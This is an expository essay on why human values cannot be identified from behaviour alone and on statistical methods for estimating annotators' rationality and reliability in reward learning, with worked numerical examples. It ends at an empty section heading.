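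If we make the strong assumption that all the defaults are zero, the learner can work out which option Ann prefers in each pair. Attention can't be negative, so the option she picks more often must be the one she values more. But the learner still knows nothing about how much more she values it.

Even the standard noisy model allows a version of the greedy pair. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward always reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly. If Ann eats the cake 88% of the time, this reward is −0.13 for eating it and −2.12 for refusing. With a β of 1, the Boltzmann rule converts that gap of about 2 back into 88%. In tasks with several steps, such a reward can still give wrong predictions once her environment changes, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a learned reward is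 the right one.

### The cost of acting anyway

A system that can't identify the reward has no cautious policy available that would do tolerably well whatever Ann wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take the proof from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong in any way.

The proof measures regret, which here means how far a policy falls short of the best policy. Take any reward function R. Let M be the highest total reward that any policy could earn under R, m the lowest, and G the total that the system's chosen policy earns. If R is the true reward, the regret is M − G. If −R is the true reward, the best possible total is −m and the system's policy earns −G, so the regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. If we choose the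 R for which M − m is largest, that difference is the largest regret possible. So for any policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Suppose a system must decide whether to fill Ann's fridge with cake. A full fridge is worth either 1 or −1 to her, and an empty one is worth the opposite. Either choice could leave her 2 worse off than the other would. If the system flips a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever she prefers, and the theorem shows that it can't guarantee a smaller loss. Ignoring what the evidence seems to favour isn't safe either. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a robot whose signal rewards standing in the shower could bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

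This is a worst-case bound. A system with good prior beliefs about people would do much better on average, but only because of those beliefs, which it could not have learned from behaviour alone.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In every science, countless theories fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The best-known formal version of this rule, which is called Occam's razor, uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A learner could give each planner-reward pair a prior probability that halves with each extra bit in its shortest program, which might make bizarre pairs improbable enough to ignore.

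Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simple pairs doesn't rule out the degenerate ones, because they are nearly as simple as any pair that fits can be. Suppose the shortest program for Ann's policy is a million bits long. Any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy once we add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because otherwise it would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits.

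The degenerate pairs come close to this limit. The indifferent planner needs only the program for the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero takes almost no space. The greedy planner is a short loop that picks the best available action. Its reward needs only the program for the policy and an instruction to return 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with one minus sign added to the planner and another to the reward.

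These estimates assume that such instructions are short, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language "c-reasonable" if none of four conversions lengthens a pair's shortest description by more than c bits. Three of the conversions turn any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, and the fourth turns it into its own negation. In such a language, converting the simplest pair that fits Ann's policy into any of the degenerate pairs adds at most c bits to the description.

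Converting (p, R) into the negated pair (−p, −R) adds at most c bits to the description length, and so does converting it back, so the two description lengths differ by at most c bits.

These proofs assume a c-reasonable language, but nobody can prove that a given language is c-reasonable for a suitably small c. One could rig a language so that the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a billion characters. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. A rigged language wouldn't help the learner, because its designer would already have to know the sensible pair.

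Other measures of simplicity don't rule out the degenerate pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent pair near the minimum, since it runs about as fast as the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also stay near the minimum if the planner can read the reward's program code. Limiting only the reward's complexity would allow the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's would allow the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would still allow a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

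### The unproved step

These results show that simplicity doesn't eliminate the wrong pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that simplicity counts against the right one. Their Conjecture 9 is that a sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, has a complexity well above the minimum. They don't prove it, and they say their case for it is mostly qualitative.

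The first argument is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a judgement. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that a policy leaves open many choices about what counts as an error. They cite Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, whose subjects disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

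The conjecture could be false even if all of this is true. The arguments show that a sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy. Suppose Ann's brain works by planning towards goals. The shortest program for her policy might then contain the sensible planner and reward. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they would contain that planner and reward too, plus some extra code that would make them slightly longer than the sensible pair.

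One possible answer, though it assumes the point in dispute, is that a sensible pair also contains a map of how far Ann falls short in each situation, and that a program for both the policy and the map must be longer than a program for the policy alone. If the shortest program for the policy already contains the sensible pair, including the map adds almost no length, so the conjecture remains open.

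The problem of the negated pair is independent of the conjecture but depends on how much a few extra bits lower the prior probability, since complexities within c bits of each other can still differ. If the two minus signs add ten bits, a prior that halves with each bit makes the version without them about a thousand times more probable. Physicists ignore theories with pointless double negations for much the same reason.

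But it's not clear which version has the extra minus signs. A program that minimises a loss is about as short as one that maximises a reward, and a list of what Ann dislikes is about as short as a list of what she likes. Those ten bits would come from the conventions of a programming language, not from anything about Ann. A physicist who picks the wrong one of two such explanations still makes all the right predictions, but a robot that picks the wrong one works against Ann.

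### One planner for many tasks

A more promising idea is to watch Ann in many tasks and assume that her planner stays the same while her rewards change. At the same junction, she turns left on her way to work and right on her way to the beach. The indifferent planner returns the same policy whatever the reward, so it can't produce both turns unless the learner treats Ann's destination as part of the situation.

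The greedy planner still fits, since each task can have its own reward for whatever she does. To exclude it, the learner can also require that rewards in new tasks be simple. This allows "get to the beach" as a reward but rules out a list of every turn, gear change and glance in the mirror. The same requirement excludes the anti-greedy planner.

The negated pair also meets both requirements, because it has a single planner and each negated reward is as simple as the original. It implies that Ann hates both the beach and her office and drives to each by mistake. It fits every new task exactly as well as the sensible pair does, so more tasks can't distinguish the two.

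Assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational, at least in simple tasks, rules out the anti-rational explanation of their behaviour. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but the learner can't get it from behaviour. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they try to learn the planner from data.

Sharing a planner across tasks also has a drawback, because the learner will tend to treat any trait that shows up in every task as part of the planner. If Ann neglects the distant future in everything she does, the learner may count this as a bias and correct for it, even if she really doesn't care about the distant future.

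### Why better predictions don't help

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without theorems in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

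Christiano's main point is that even a perfect model of a person's behaviour only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the system must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Engineers normally build a model, measure how well it predicts, and improve it, but better predictions don't identify the mistakes. Christiano says the model of error "isn't an afterthought", since it determines which parts of the behaviour the system keeps. He also doubts that a principled search for what the brain optimises would help, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

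Christiano grants that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Relying on this requires assuming that a given task falls in such a domain. He thinks that assumption probably fails for designing a city or running a company, where a decision's consequences spread far beyond any simple domain.

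### Scoring a utility function by how rarely it's achieved

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a programme for a mathematical theory of agents, rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. Kosoy argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function if the learner asks how good the person is at pursuing it. An outside summary of her proposal, *PreDCA*, gives the formula. The probability that a person has utility function U is proportional to

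2^(−K(U)) / (chance that a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does)

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A utility function scores well if it's simple and if few policies would achieve as much of it.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Ann's policy takes 700 bits to describe. The random policies come from random programs, so simple policies are more common than complex ones. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the formula's value.

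| Utility function | Bits to describe it | Chance that a random policy does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | about 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for doing exactly what Ann does | about 700 | about 2^(−700) | 0 |
| What Ann sensibly wants | 100 | 2^(−300) | 200 |
| The negative of that | about 100 | about 1 | −100 |

Every policy does equally well under a utility function of zero, so Ann's policy gets no credit under it. Under a utility function that rewards matching her policy exactly, she gets credit because very few policies do so, but describing that function takes as many bits as the rarity adds. The negated utility function loses because nearly any policy would do as well under it as Ann's does. This improves on the simplicity prior, which can't distinguish the last two rows.

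The method works because it adds an assumption that people are much better than chance at getting what they want, which excludes the anti-rational Ann from the start. The assumption is reasonable, but it is still the kind of premise about how reward and behaviour are related that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner must have. It can also mislead when a bias is strong and regular. Suppose Ann eats every slice of cake she is offered. Adding "and eat cake" to her utility function lengthens it by a few bits and may make her behaviour look more successful than it is, in which case the learner would treat her weakness as a goal.

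Kosoy names further gaps, starting from the case where the person's prior beliefs about the world are known. She conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from minor differences. This was false as first stated, though other versions may hold. She also expects inference to become accurate only as agents approach perfection, and perfect agents need no help. For imperfect agents, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of a more capable assistant, so she looks for other advantages to give the assistant, such as more computing power.

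### Looking inside the head

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to behaviour, so a learner could instead examine how a person decides what to do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that her opponent probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want him to win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

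If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half is evidently playing to win money. But this inference assumes that variable names such as "card estimate" are accurate. Brains have no such labels, so reading a brain this way requires an added assumption, namely a theory of what its internal states represent.

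*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, has an example with no labels. A machine's complete program is to press button 0 until an outsider presses button X, and then to press button 1 until the outsider presses X again. One could say that the machine wants button 0 pressed and X forces it to act against its wishes, that it wants button 1 pressed and X sets it free, or that X changes what it wants. Knowing the whole program doesn't settle which account is right.

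### Normative assumptions

People attribute desires and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Such an assumption favours one pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour can confirm or refute it. People can only judge it by whether it leads to conclusions about values that they accept on reflection.

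The learner could assume, for example, that people who say they regret doing something would have been better off not doing it. If Ann says she regrets eating the cake, her reward must then be higher for refusing it than for eating it. That excludes the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, as well as the greedy pair and the negated sensible pair.

The anti-greedy pair remains possible, because its reward is also higher for refusing. It implies that Ann wants to refuse the cake and also wants to keep quiet about her regret, and fails at both. But observing more behaviour now helps. Suppose Ann also takes a longer route home to avoid the bakery and asks her friends not to bring dessert. The sensible pair explains all of this by one goal, her health. The anti-greedy pair also requires that she dislike the longer route and dislike asking her friends. As such cases accumulate, a learner that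 prefers simple rewards has good reason to choose the sensible pair, though that preference would not be enough without the assumption about regret.

The assumption is too crude as it stands. People politely claim to love gifts they dislike and to regret missing parties they were glad to avoid. Some people regret nearly every choice they make, so their regret reveals little about any particular choice. A learner could add exceptions for polite company and for chronic regretters, but each exception makes the preference for simplicity less useful.

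The learner could instead ask Ann whether she meant what she said about the cake, but it would then have to assume that her answers to such questions are more trustworthy than her first remark. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

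## Comparing people on shared questions without known answers

A learner with many annotators but no answer key can check them against one another if it assumes that they share one reward or that each question has one right answer. The answers alone can't establish that assumption, but if it holds, any disagreement means that somebody is wrong, and the pattern of disagreements shows who is wrong most often.

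### One pair, many people

Rachel Freedman and colleagues give the simplest version in *Active teacher selection for reward learning*. Every annotator compares the same two items many times. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person's log-odds of picking the better item equal β times the utility gap, and the gap is the same for everybody. Their Theorem 6.1 amounts to

ln(1/P − 1) = β × gap

where P is the chance that the person picks the worse item. Each person's estimate contains the same unknown gap, so the learner gets every β up to a common factor. If Ann picks the better item 88% of the time and Bob 73%, their estimates are about 2 and 1, and Ann's β is twice Bob's. A learner that happens to know the gap can divide by it and get each β outright.

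Everyone has to compare the same pair of items. If Ann compares two items with a gap of 2 and Bob compares two with a gap of 1, Ann's β will look twice as large as Bob's even if they are equal.

The theorem also assumes that no β is negative, so nobody picks the worse item more than half the time in the long run. Some violations of the theorem's assumptions show up in the data. If Ann picks x 88% of the time and Bob picks y 73% of the time, no shared gap with non-negative βs fits both of them. But if Ann cares twice as much as Bob about everything, the learner can't detect this from the data.

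Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated annotators with βs of 0.01 and 1.0. They ran a random policy for 1,000 steps, estimated both βs, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1.0. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they consider accurate. But whenever the better annotator gets the larger estimate, the rescaling sets that estimate to its true value, so almost all of the error must come from the annotator at 0.01. If the 0.061 averages over both annotators, the typical error for the worse one is about 0.35, or 35 times the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a careful annotator from one who answers at random in most runs, but it gives little evidence about whether the procedure could rank two annotators with βs of 0.7 and 1.0.

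The paper's second application treats COVID-19 tests as annotators. A test "prefers" a healthy patient to an infected one with a probability equal to its sensitivity, the share of infections it detects. The utilities range from 8.0 for a patient with no symptoms to 0.5 for one with a fever, so by the paper's method each β should be the log-odds of the sensitivity divided by the difference of 7.5. The published values appear to be the log-odds without that division.

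| Test | Published β | Accuracy at a gap of 1 | Accuracy at a gap of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 58.9% | 93.7% |
| Antigen | 1.32 | 78.9% | 99.995% |
| RT-PCR | 2.54 | 92.7% | over 99.9999% |

The sensitivities in the middle column are believable, unlike those in the last column. But the antigen test's β of 1.32 is still unexplained. *Error in Results, Discussion, and Table* (2021), a correction to the antigen study that the paper cites, reports a combined sensitivity of 96.2% for that test, which would give a β of 0.43 with the division and 3.23 without it.

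Skipping the division preserves the ratios between the tests, which is all the theorem guarantees when the gap is unknown. But the simulation then combines the βs with utilities that have a gap of 7.5, so its tests are much more accurate than the sensitivities in the middle column suggest. Its results probably understate how much testing a real trial would need.

### Deciding whom to ask

Freedman and colleagues want the βs for planning. In their set-up, a "hidden utility bandit", a system repeatedly chooses between acting, which earns a reward it can't see, and paying to ask one annotator to compare two items. Their method, active teacher selection, plans several steps ahead by simulating how possible answers would change its beliefs and what it would do next. Barnett and colleagues' restaurant recommender looked only one question ahead and never had to act.

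The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has mostly application papers and another mostly benchmark papers. The first is better if an application paper is worth 8 but worse if it's worth 6, so knowing the order of the three types isn't enough. The system can consult three professors, with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. The professor with a β of 50 practically never misranks two types, so this professor's answers reveal only the order.

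Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps on 20 such tasks, active teacher selection earned more and estimated the papers' values more accurately than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped learning. A version that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time usually failed to find the best conference. The comparison with the fixed-period methods overstates the advantage of active teacher selection, though, because those methods estimated utilities only from the professor with a β of 0.01, who ranks an application paper above a theory paper just 52% of the time.

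In the vaccine trial, active teacher selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A baseline that never tested anyone earned slightly more, because tests reduce earnings, but it never learned which vaccine worked. In both examples the system receives the βs as inputs. Freedman and colleagues note that it could treat them as unknowns too, but this would make the planning problem much larger.

### Three people and no answer key

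Many annotation tasks ask for a fact, such as whether a comment is abusive. On these tasks, the learner can measure a person's reliability as the share of questions they get right. Answers from three people are enough to estimate this share without an answer key.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol label the same comments, with accuracies a, b and c. Assume that their errors are independent, and symmetric, meaning that each person errs equally often on abusive and harmless comments. Ann and Bob agree when both are right or both are wrong:

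agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). We write A for 2a − 1, so A is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. We define B and C the same way.

Ann and Bob agree on 74% of the comments, Ann and Carol on 58%, and Bob and Carol on 56%. So

A × B = 0.48, A × C = 0.16, B × C = 0.12

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives A² = 0.64, so A is 0.8 or −0.8. The accuracies of Ann, Bob and Carol are therefore either 90%, 80% and 60%, or 10%, 20% and 40%.

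Two people wouldn't be enough. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits 100% and 74%.

More comments can't show the learner whether accuracy is 90% or 10%. If every comment that seems abusive were harmless, and every comment that seems harmless were abusive, all three people would be mostly wrong but would still agree at the same rates. This is a milder version of the problem with the negated planner and reward, and the learner must also resolve it by making an assumption. It usually assumes that most people do better than chance, which is safe for abusive comments but much less safe for questions on which a misconception is common.

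The estimate also needs a lot of data when one of the three people has low accuracy. With 1,000 comments, the standard error on Ann's accuracy is about 5 percentage points, because Carol's answers are close to guesses. If Carol were as accurate as Bob, the standard error would be under 2 points.

Knowing the accuracies changes what the learner concludes. When Ann disagrees with both of the others, her answer counts for odds of 9 to 1, and theirs count for 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1. If abusive and harmless comments are equally common, the combined odds are 9 to 6 in Ann's favor, so she is right in 60% of these cases. Majority voting would get 87.6% of all comments right, compared with 90% for Ann alone.

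In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that drops the symmetry assumption and allows any number of people and labels. Each person gets a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label when each label is the true one. Carol's might show that she misses a lot of abuse but rarely flags a harmless comment. The method usually starts from the majority vote on every item and provisionally treats those labels as true to estimate each person's error rates. It then uses the error rates to recompute how probable each label is for each item, as with Ann's odds above, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation.

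The result the method settles on depends on its starting point. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) ran it on three simulated annotators, one right 90% of the time and the other two right 10% of the time. The method settled on the consensus of the two inaccurate annotators. A language model trained on the resulting labels answered 18.6% of a set of three-option biomedical questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for a model trained on the raw labels with no attempt to judge the annotators.

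### Letting the model stand in for the other annotators

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each item, and a limited budget often buys only one. Ghiasvand and colleagues get around this by estimating reliability while they train the language model. The model learns from everyone's labels on other questions, and its prediction takes the place of a second annotator. They model the chance that annotator i gives label y as

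e × (the model's probability for y) + (1 − e)/K

where K is the number of possible labels and e is the annotator's expertise, between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this β, but it's a proportion and not a rationality coefficient.) An annotator with an e of 1 follows the model's predictions and one with an e of 0 guesses. This is the slip model again, with e equal to 1 minus the slip rate. Training adjusts the model and every e together, so an annotator whose labels keep departing from the predictions has less and less effect on them.

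Ghiasvand and colleagues tried this on four datasets with labels from real people. On Wikipedia comments that workers had labelled as personal attacks or not, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4% using one label per comment. With all the labels for each comment, REALM reached 93.5%, against 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for majority voting. Training on the correct answers gave 96.3%. On a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference, as expected.

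The labels come from real annotators, but the crowds are not typical, because for each dataset the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers (150 of each for the Wikipedia comments). This selection widens the differences in annotator quality that the method uses, so the method would probably help less with an ordinary crowd.

REALM was also tested on five multiple-choice benchmarks with simulated annotators whose accuracy could be set. REALM beat training on the raw labels in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5 points on average. It ranked the annotators correctly in every pool of three.

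The paper compares the learned e with each annotator's actual accuracy and finds that e is too low for bad annotators. But e should be lower than accuracy, because a pure guesser is right 1/K of the time. An accuracy of p implies an e of (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K). The table compares the learned e with this implied value for a pool whose members were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time.

| Benchmark | Options | 90% accurate: implied e | Learned e | 50% accurate: implied e | Learned e |
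|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |

Recovery is excellent on OpenBookQA and RiddleSense, but on ARC and PubMedQA the method badly overrates the middling annotator. Annotators with 10% accuracy are below chance on all five benchmarks, which implies a negative e. The formula doesn't allow negative values, so the best estimates it can give for these annotators are near 0.

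The clear failure is PIQA, where each question has two options. With one good annotator and two bad ones, the method gave the good one an e of only 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that with two options the formula can barely distinguish a model's prediction from a guess. The sign problem makes this worse, because somebody who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions is giving the wrong answer 90% of the time, not guessing. With two such people in a pool of three, most annotators no longer beat chance, and a model that learned all the wrong answers would fit the labels better than one that learned the right ones.

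The largest model trained on the raw labels did roughly that, and scored 26%. REALM scored 76%, nearly as high as training on the correct answers. Nothing in the labels favoured the right answers, so the model probably relied on physical common sense from its pre-training. That was not enough for a smaller model trained on labels from one good annotator and nine bad ones, where REALM scored only 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

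### Learning the reward and every β together

Preferences usually have no right answer, so the learner has to estimate a reward and everyone's β at once. The log-odds of people's choices form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of items. If everyone shares one reward, each entry is the person's β times the pair's utility gap, and every row is a multiple of every other. The learner can fill in missing entries from this pattern, so not everyone has to answer every question. Shejole and colleagues connect this to matrix sensing, which means reconstructing a matrix with a simple structure from limited measurements.

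The usual way to fit such a model is to alternate between estimating the rewards and estimating the βs, since each is an ordinary regression when the other is known. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, alternate small updates to each. They prove that the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, provided the starting point is close enough to the truth and some further conditions hold.

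The model computes β from personal details such as age, education and location, rather than estimating it separately for each person. To set the scale, the weight of one of these details is fixed at 1. Because this is a choice of unit, the absolute βs mean nothing on their own, but comparisons between groups are meaningful if the groups share a reward.

Another difficulty in estimating a β for each person is that most people give few answers. *PEBS* uses a standard statistical remedy called shrinkage, but applies it to scores rather than comparisons. It fits a line for each rater that relates the reward model's output to that rater's scores, then pulls each line towards the average line. The lines for raters with little data move the most. If slopes have a variance of 1 across raters, and the sampling error in Bob's slope has a variance of 3, his own estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 3), or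 a quarter.

On PRISM, where scores are out of 100, fitting one line for all raters gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced it to 23.7, and shrinking those lines reduced it to 23.3. Much of the improvement came from raters' different starting points and remained even when the reward model's outputs were shuffled. Differences in slope contributed less. A slope also isn't a β, because a careful rater who uses only the scores from 40 to 60 will have a shallow slope.

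### Flipping the answers of reversed annotators

If β can be negative, a person who reliably picks the worse option is as informative as one who reliably picks the better one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a "trust" value that multiplies the utility gap, as β does, but can be negative. The method learns trust and reward together. Trust rises for annotators who agree with the reward learned so far, moves towards zero for those who answer randomly, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree, so their votes are counted in reverse.

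If enough people compare the same pairs, their answers provably determine the trust values and the reward up to a common scale, an added constant and a sign. Setting the largest trust value to 1 or −1 fixes the scale. The sign remains undetermined, and a robot trained with the wrong sign does the opposite of what people want.

In Hosseini and colleagues' method, the majority of annotators determines the sign. The method starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so the first update follows whichever side has more annotators, and later updates reinforce that direction. It found the right sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed one, and the wrong sign in all 200 with one reliable and three reversed. When it started from a large random reward instead, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs with three reliable annotators and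 one reversed one.

With ten annotators, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered those who reversed their answers, and close to chance when the two groups were tied. An annotator who reversed only some answers got a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the method gave that person's answers little or no weight instead of flipping them. On simulated robot tasks where one in four annotators reversed their answers, the method also learned better behaviour than a standard method that weights everyone equally.

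Hosseini and colleagues describe an alternative by Czempin and colleagues, who allow no negative expertise and use a trusted subset of the data to choose among versions of the trained model. This requires someone to know whom to trust, whereas Hosseini and colleagues rely on a headcount.

In the robot tasks, no two annotators compared the same pair, so the theorem doesn't apply. The annotators' answers still affect one another through the single reward function they all help train, much as in REALM. Hosseini and colleagues say that this helps in practice but proves nothing about identifiability.

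### Dissent counted as error

All these methods treat disagreement about values as a mistake. Suppose that 70 annotators share one set of values, and another 30 agree with them on three quarters of the questions but prefer the opposite option on the rest. All 100 are equally rational, with a β of 1, and every utility gap is 2, so each person picks the option they prefer 88% of the time.

A learner that fits one shared reward, with the majority's β set to 1, will give the minority a β of about 0.6. It also misjudges the contested questions. If it gave everyone the same β, it would infer a gap of 0.63 in the majority's favour, but estimating β for each group raises that gap to about 1.05. The minority then counts for less, and on the contested questions this happens because they disagree with the majority.

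If the 30 wanted the opposite on every question, the result would be worse. Their answers would look the same as those of Hosseini and colleagues' reversed annotators, so the method would count each honest vote against the majority as a vote for it.

A learner can sometimes tell dissent from carelessness. In the example, the minority's log-odds are 2 on most questions and −2 on the contested ones, so their row in the table isn't a multiple of the majority's. A careless person's log-odds would be closer to zero on every question but have the same sign as the majority's. About ten answers per person on the contested questions would usually be enough to see the difference. But the analyst has to know which questions to group together, and fitting a single β for each person averages over the questions and hides the difference.

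Liu, Lu and Sun applied their model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. They report that people aged 55 to 64 and people in the United States are more rational than the baseline groups, by 0.28 and 0.16. They also report that people who listed their religion or education as "other" are slightly less rational. The confidence intervals are narrow and exclude zero.

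But those intervals depend on the assumption that the groups share a reward. A group would score low if its tastes in chatbot answers differed from the average, however carefully its members chose, and high if its tastes were typical. The figures may partly measure care, but calling them differences in rationality goes well beyond the evidence.

*PEBS* gives some reason to doubt that such groupings explain much. It compared the fitted lines of 1,394 PRISM raters with six personal characteristics. After correction for multiple tests, only the relationship between gender and a rater's starting point remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This doesn't rule out dissent on particular topics, which a single line per rater would hide.

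The same danger arises when a system chooses whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated βs could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system might then stop consulting some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for such patterns and putting fairness constraints on how the system distributes its questions.

Filtering out suspicious answers one at a time doesn't solve the problem. *PrefMoE* (2026) compared several methods on simulated movement tasks, increasing the number of annotators while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. A method that filtered out apparently corrupted labels did notably worse as annotators were added, because many of those labels reflected real differences in preference. The paper's own method, which learns several reward models, was barely affected.

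A learner can also give each person their own reward function. Freedman's follow-up, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), builds on a technique that learns a few basic reward functions from everyone's answers and describes each annotator by a set of weights on those functions. Dissenters then get different weights instead of a low β.

A learner that stops assuming shared values can no longer use other people to measure Ann's reliability, and it can't recover β from her weights alone. The proportions among her weights show what she values, but their overall size mixes how careful she is with how much she cares.

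### Errors that people share

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if people err independently. Suppose Bob and Carol always give the same answer, perhaps because they use the same unreliable website, and are right 60% of the time. Ann works alone, is right 90% of the time, and agrees with each of them on 58% of the questions. The three-person calculation then gives accuracies of 100% for Bob and Carol and 58% for Ann, which fit the agreement rates perfectly.

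Adding a fourth person would reveal this, because four people have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the rates must satisfy extra conditions. If Dan is the fourth annotator and D is defined like A, B and C, the figure for Ann and Bob times the one for Carol and Dan should equal the figure for Ann and Dan times the one for Bob and Carol. If Dan works alone and is right 80% of the time, the two products are 0.02 and 0.48.

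Differences in difficulty can also make errors coincide, even if nobody copies. Suppose half of the questions are hard, and three people get every easy question right and guess on the hard ones. Each pair agrees 75% of the time, and each person is right 75% of the time, but the calculation gives all three an accuracy of 85%. A fourth such person would make this error only a little easier to detect, because all four would agree on 56% of the questions and the model predicts 53%. Ghiasvand and colleagues mention that Whitehill and colleagues extended Dawid and Skene's approach to estimate the difficulty of each item as well. The Boltzmann rule already allows for difficulty through the utility gap.

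Neither remedy works on an error that everybody makes. If all the annotators favour assertive answers over factual ones to the same degree, they will agree with one another, and the learner will count the assertive answers as correct and the annotators as reliable. An annotator who checks the facts will disagree with the rest and get a lower score. To find the error, the learner needs at least a few questions with correct answers supplied by another source.

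## Calibrating each person on questions with known answers

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013) that all 155 students who guessed the prices of 80 household items tended to guess too low. A learner that has the true prices of a few items can measure how far below those prices each student tends to guess and correct the student's other guesses.

Crowdsourcing companies call questions with known answers gold questions. Reward learning has a more ambitious version called the calibration reward, in which the learner tells a person what to value and measures how well the person pursues it. This lets the learner estimate β without circularity, but the learner must assume that the person adopts the reward and pursues it as they would their own.

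### Fitting β to a known reward

The learner has Ann answer questions under the calibration reward and finds the β that makes her answers most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). It then holds that β fixed and infers her own reward from her ordinary choices.

Suppose Ann plays a game in which every option earns points. On ten questions the better option is worth 1 point more, and she gets seven right. On another ten it is worth 2 points more, and she gets nine right. Her errors lose her 5 points in total. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β under the Boltzmann rule is the value at which the expected loss equals this actual loss. A β of 1 predicts 2.7 errors on the 1-point questions and 1.2 on the 2-point questions, for an expected loss of 5.1 points, so the estimate is just over 1.

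If Ann then picks film x over film y 88% of the time, her log-odds are about 2, and dividing by a β of 1 gives a utility gap of 2. But this assumes that she chooses as carefully for a point as for one unit of her own reward. If the game bores her, she will play carelessly, the learner will underestimate her β, and every gap it infers between films will be too large. Comparing Ann with Bob also requires that points matter equally to both of them. The learner therefore resolves the scale ambiguity only by assuming something about how much people care about the calibration task.

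### Knowing which option is better, and by how much

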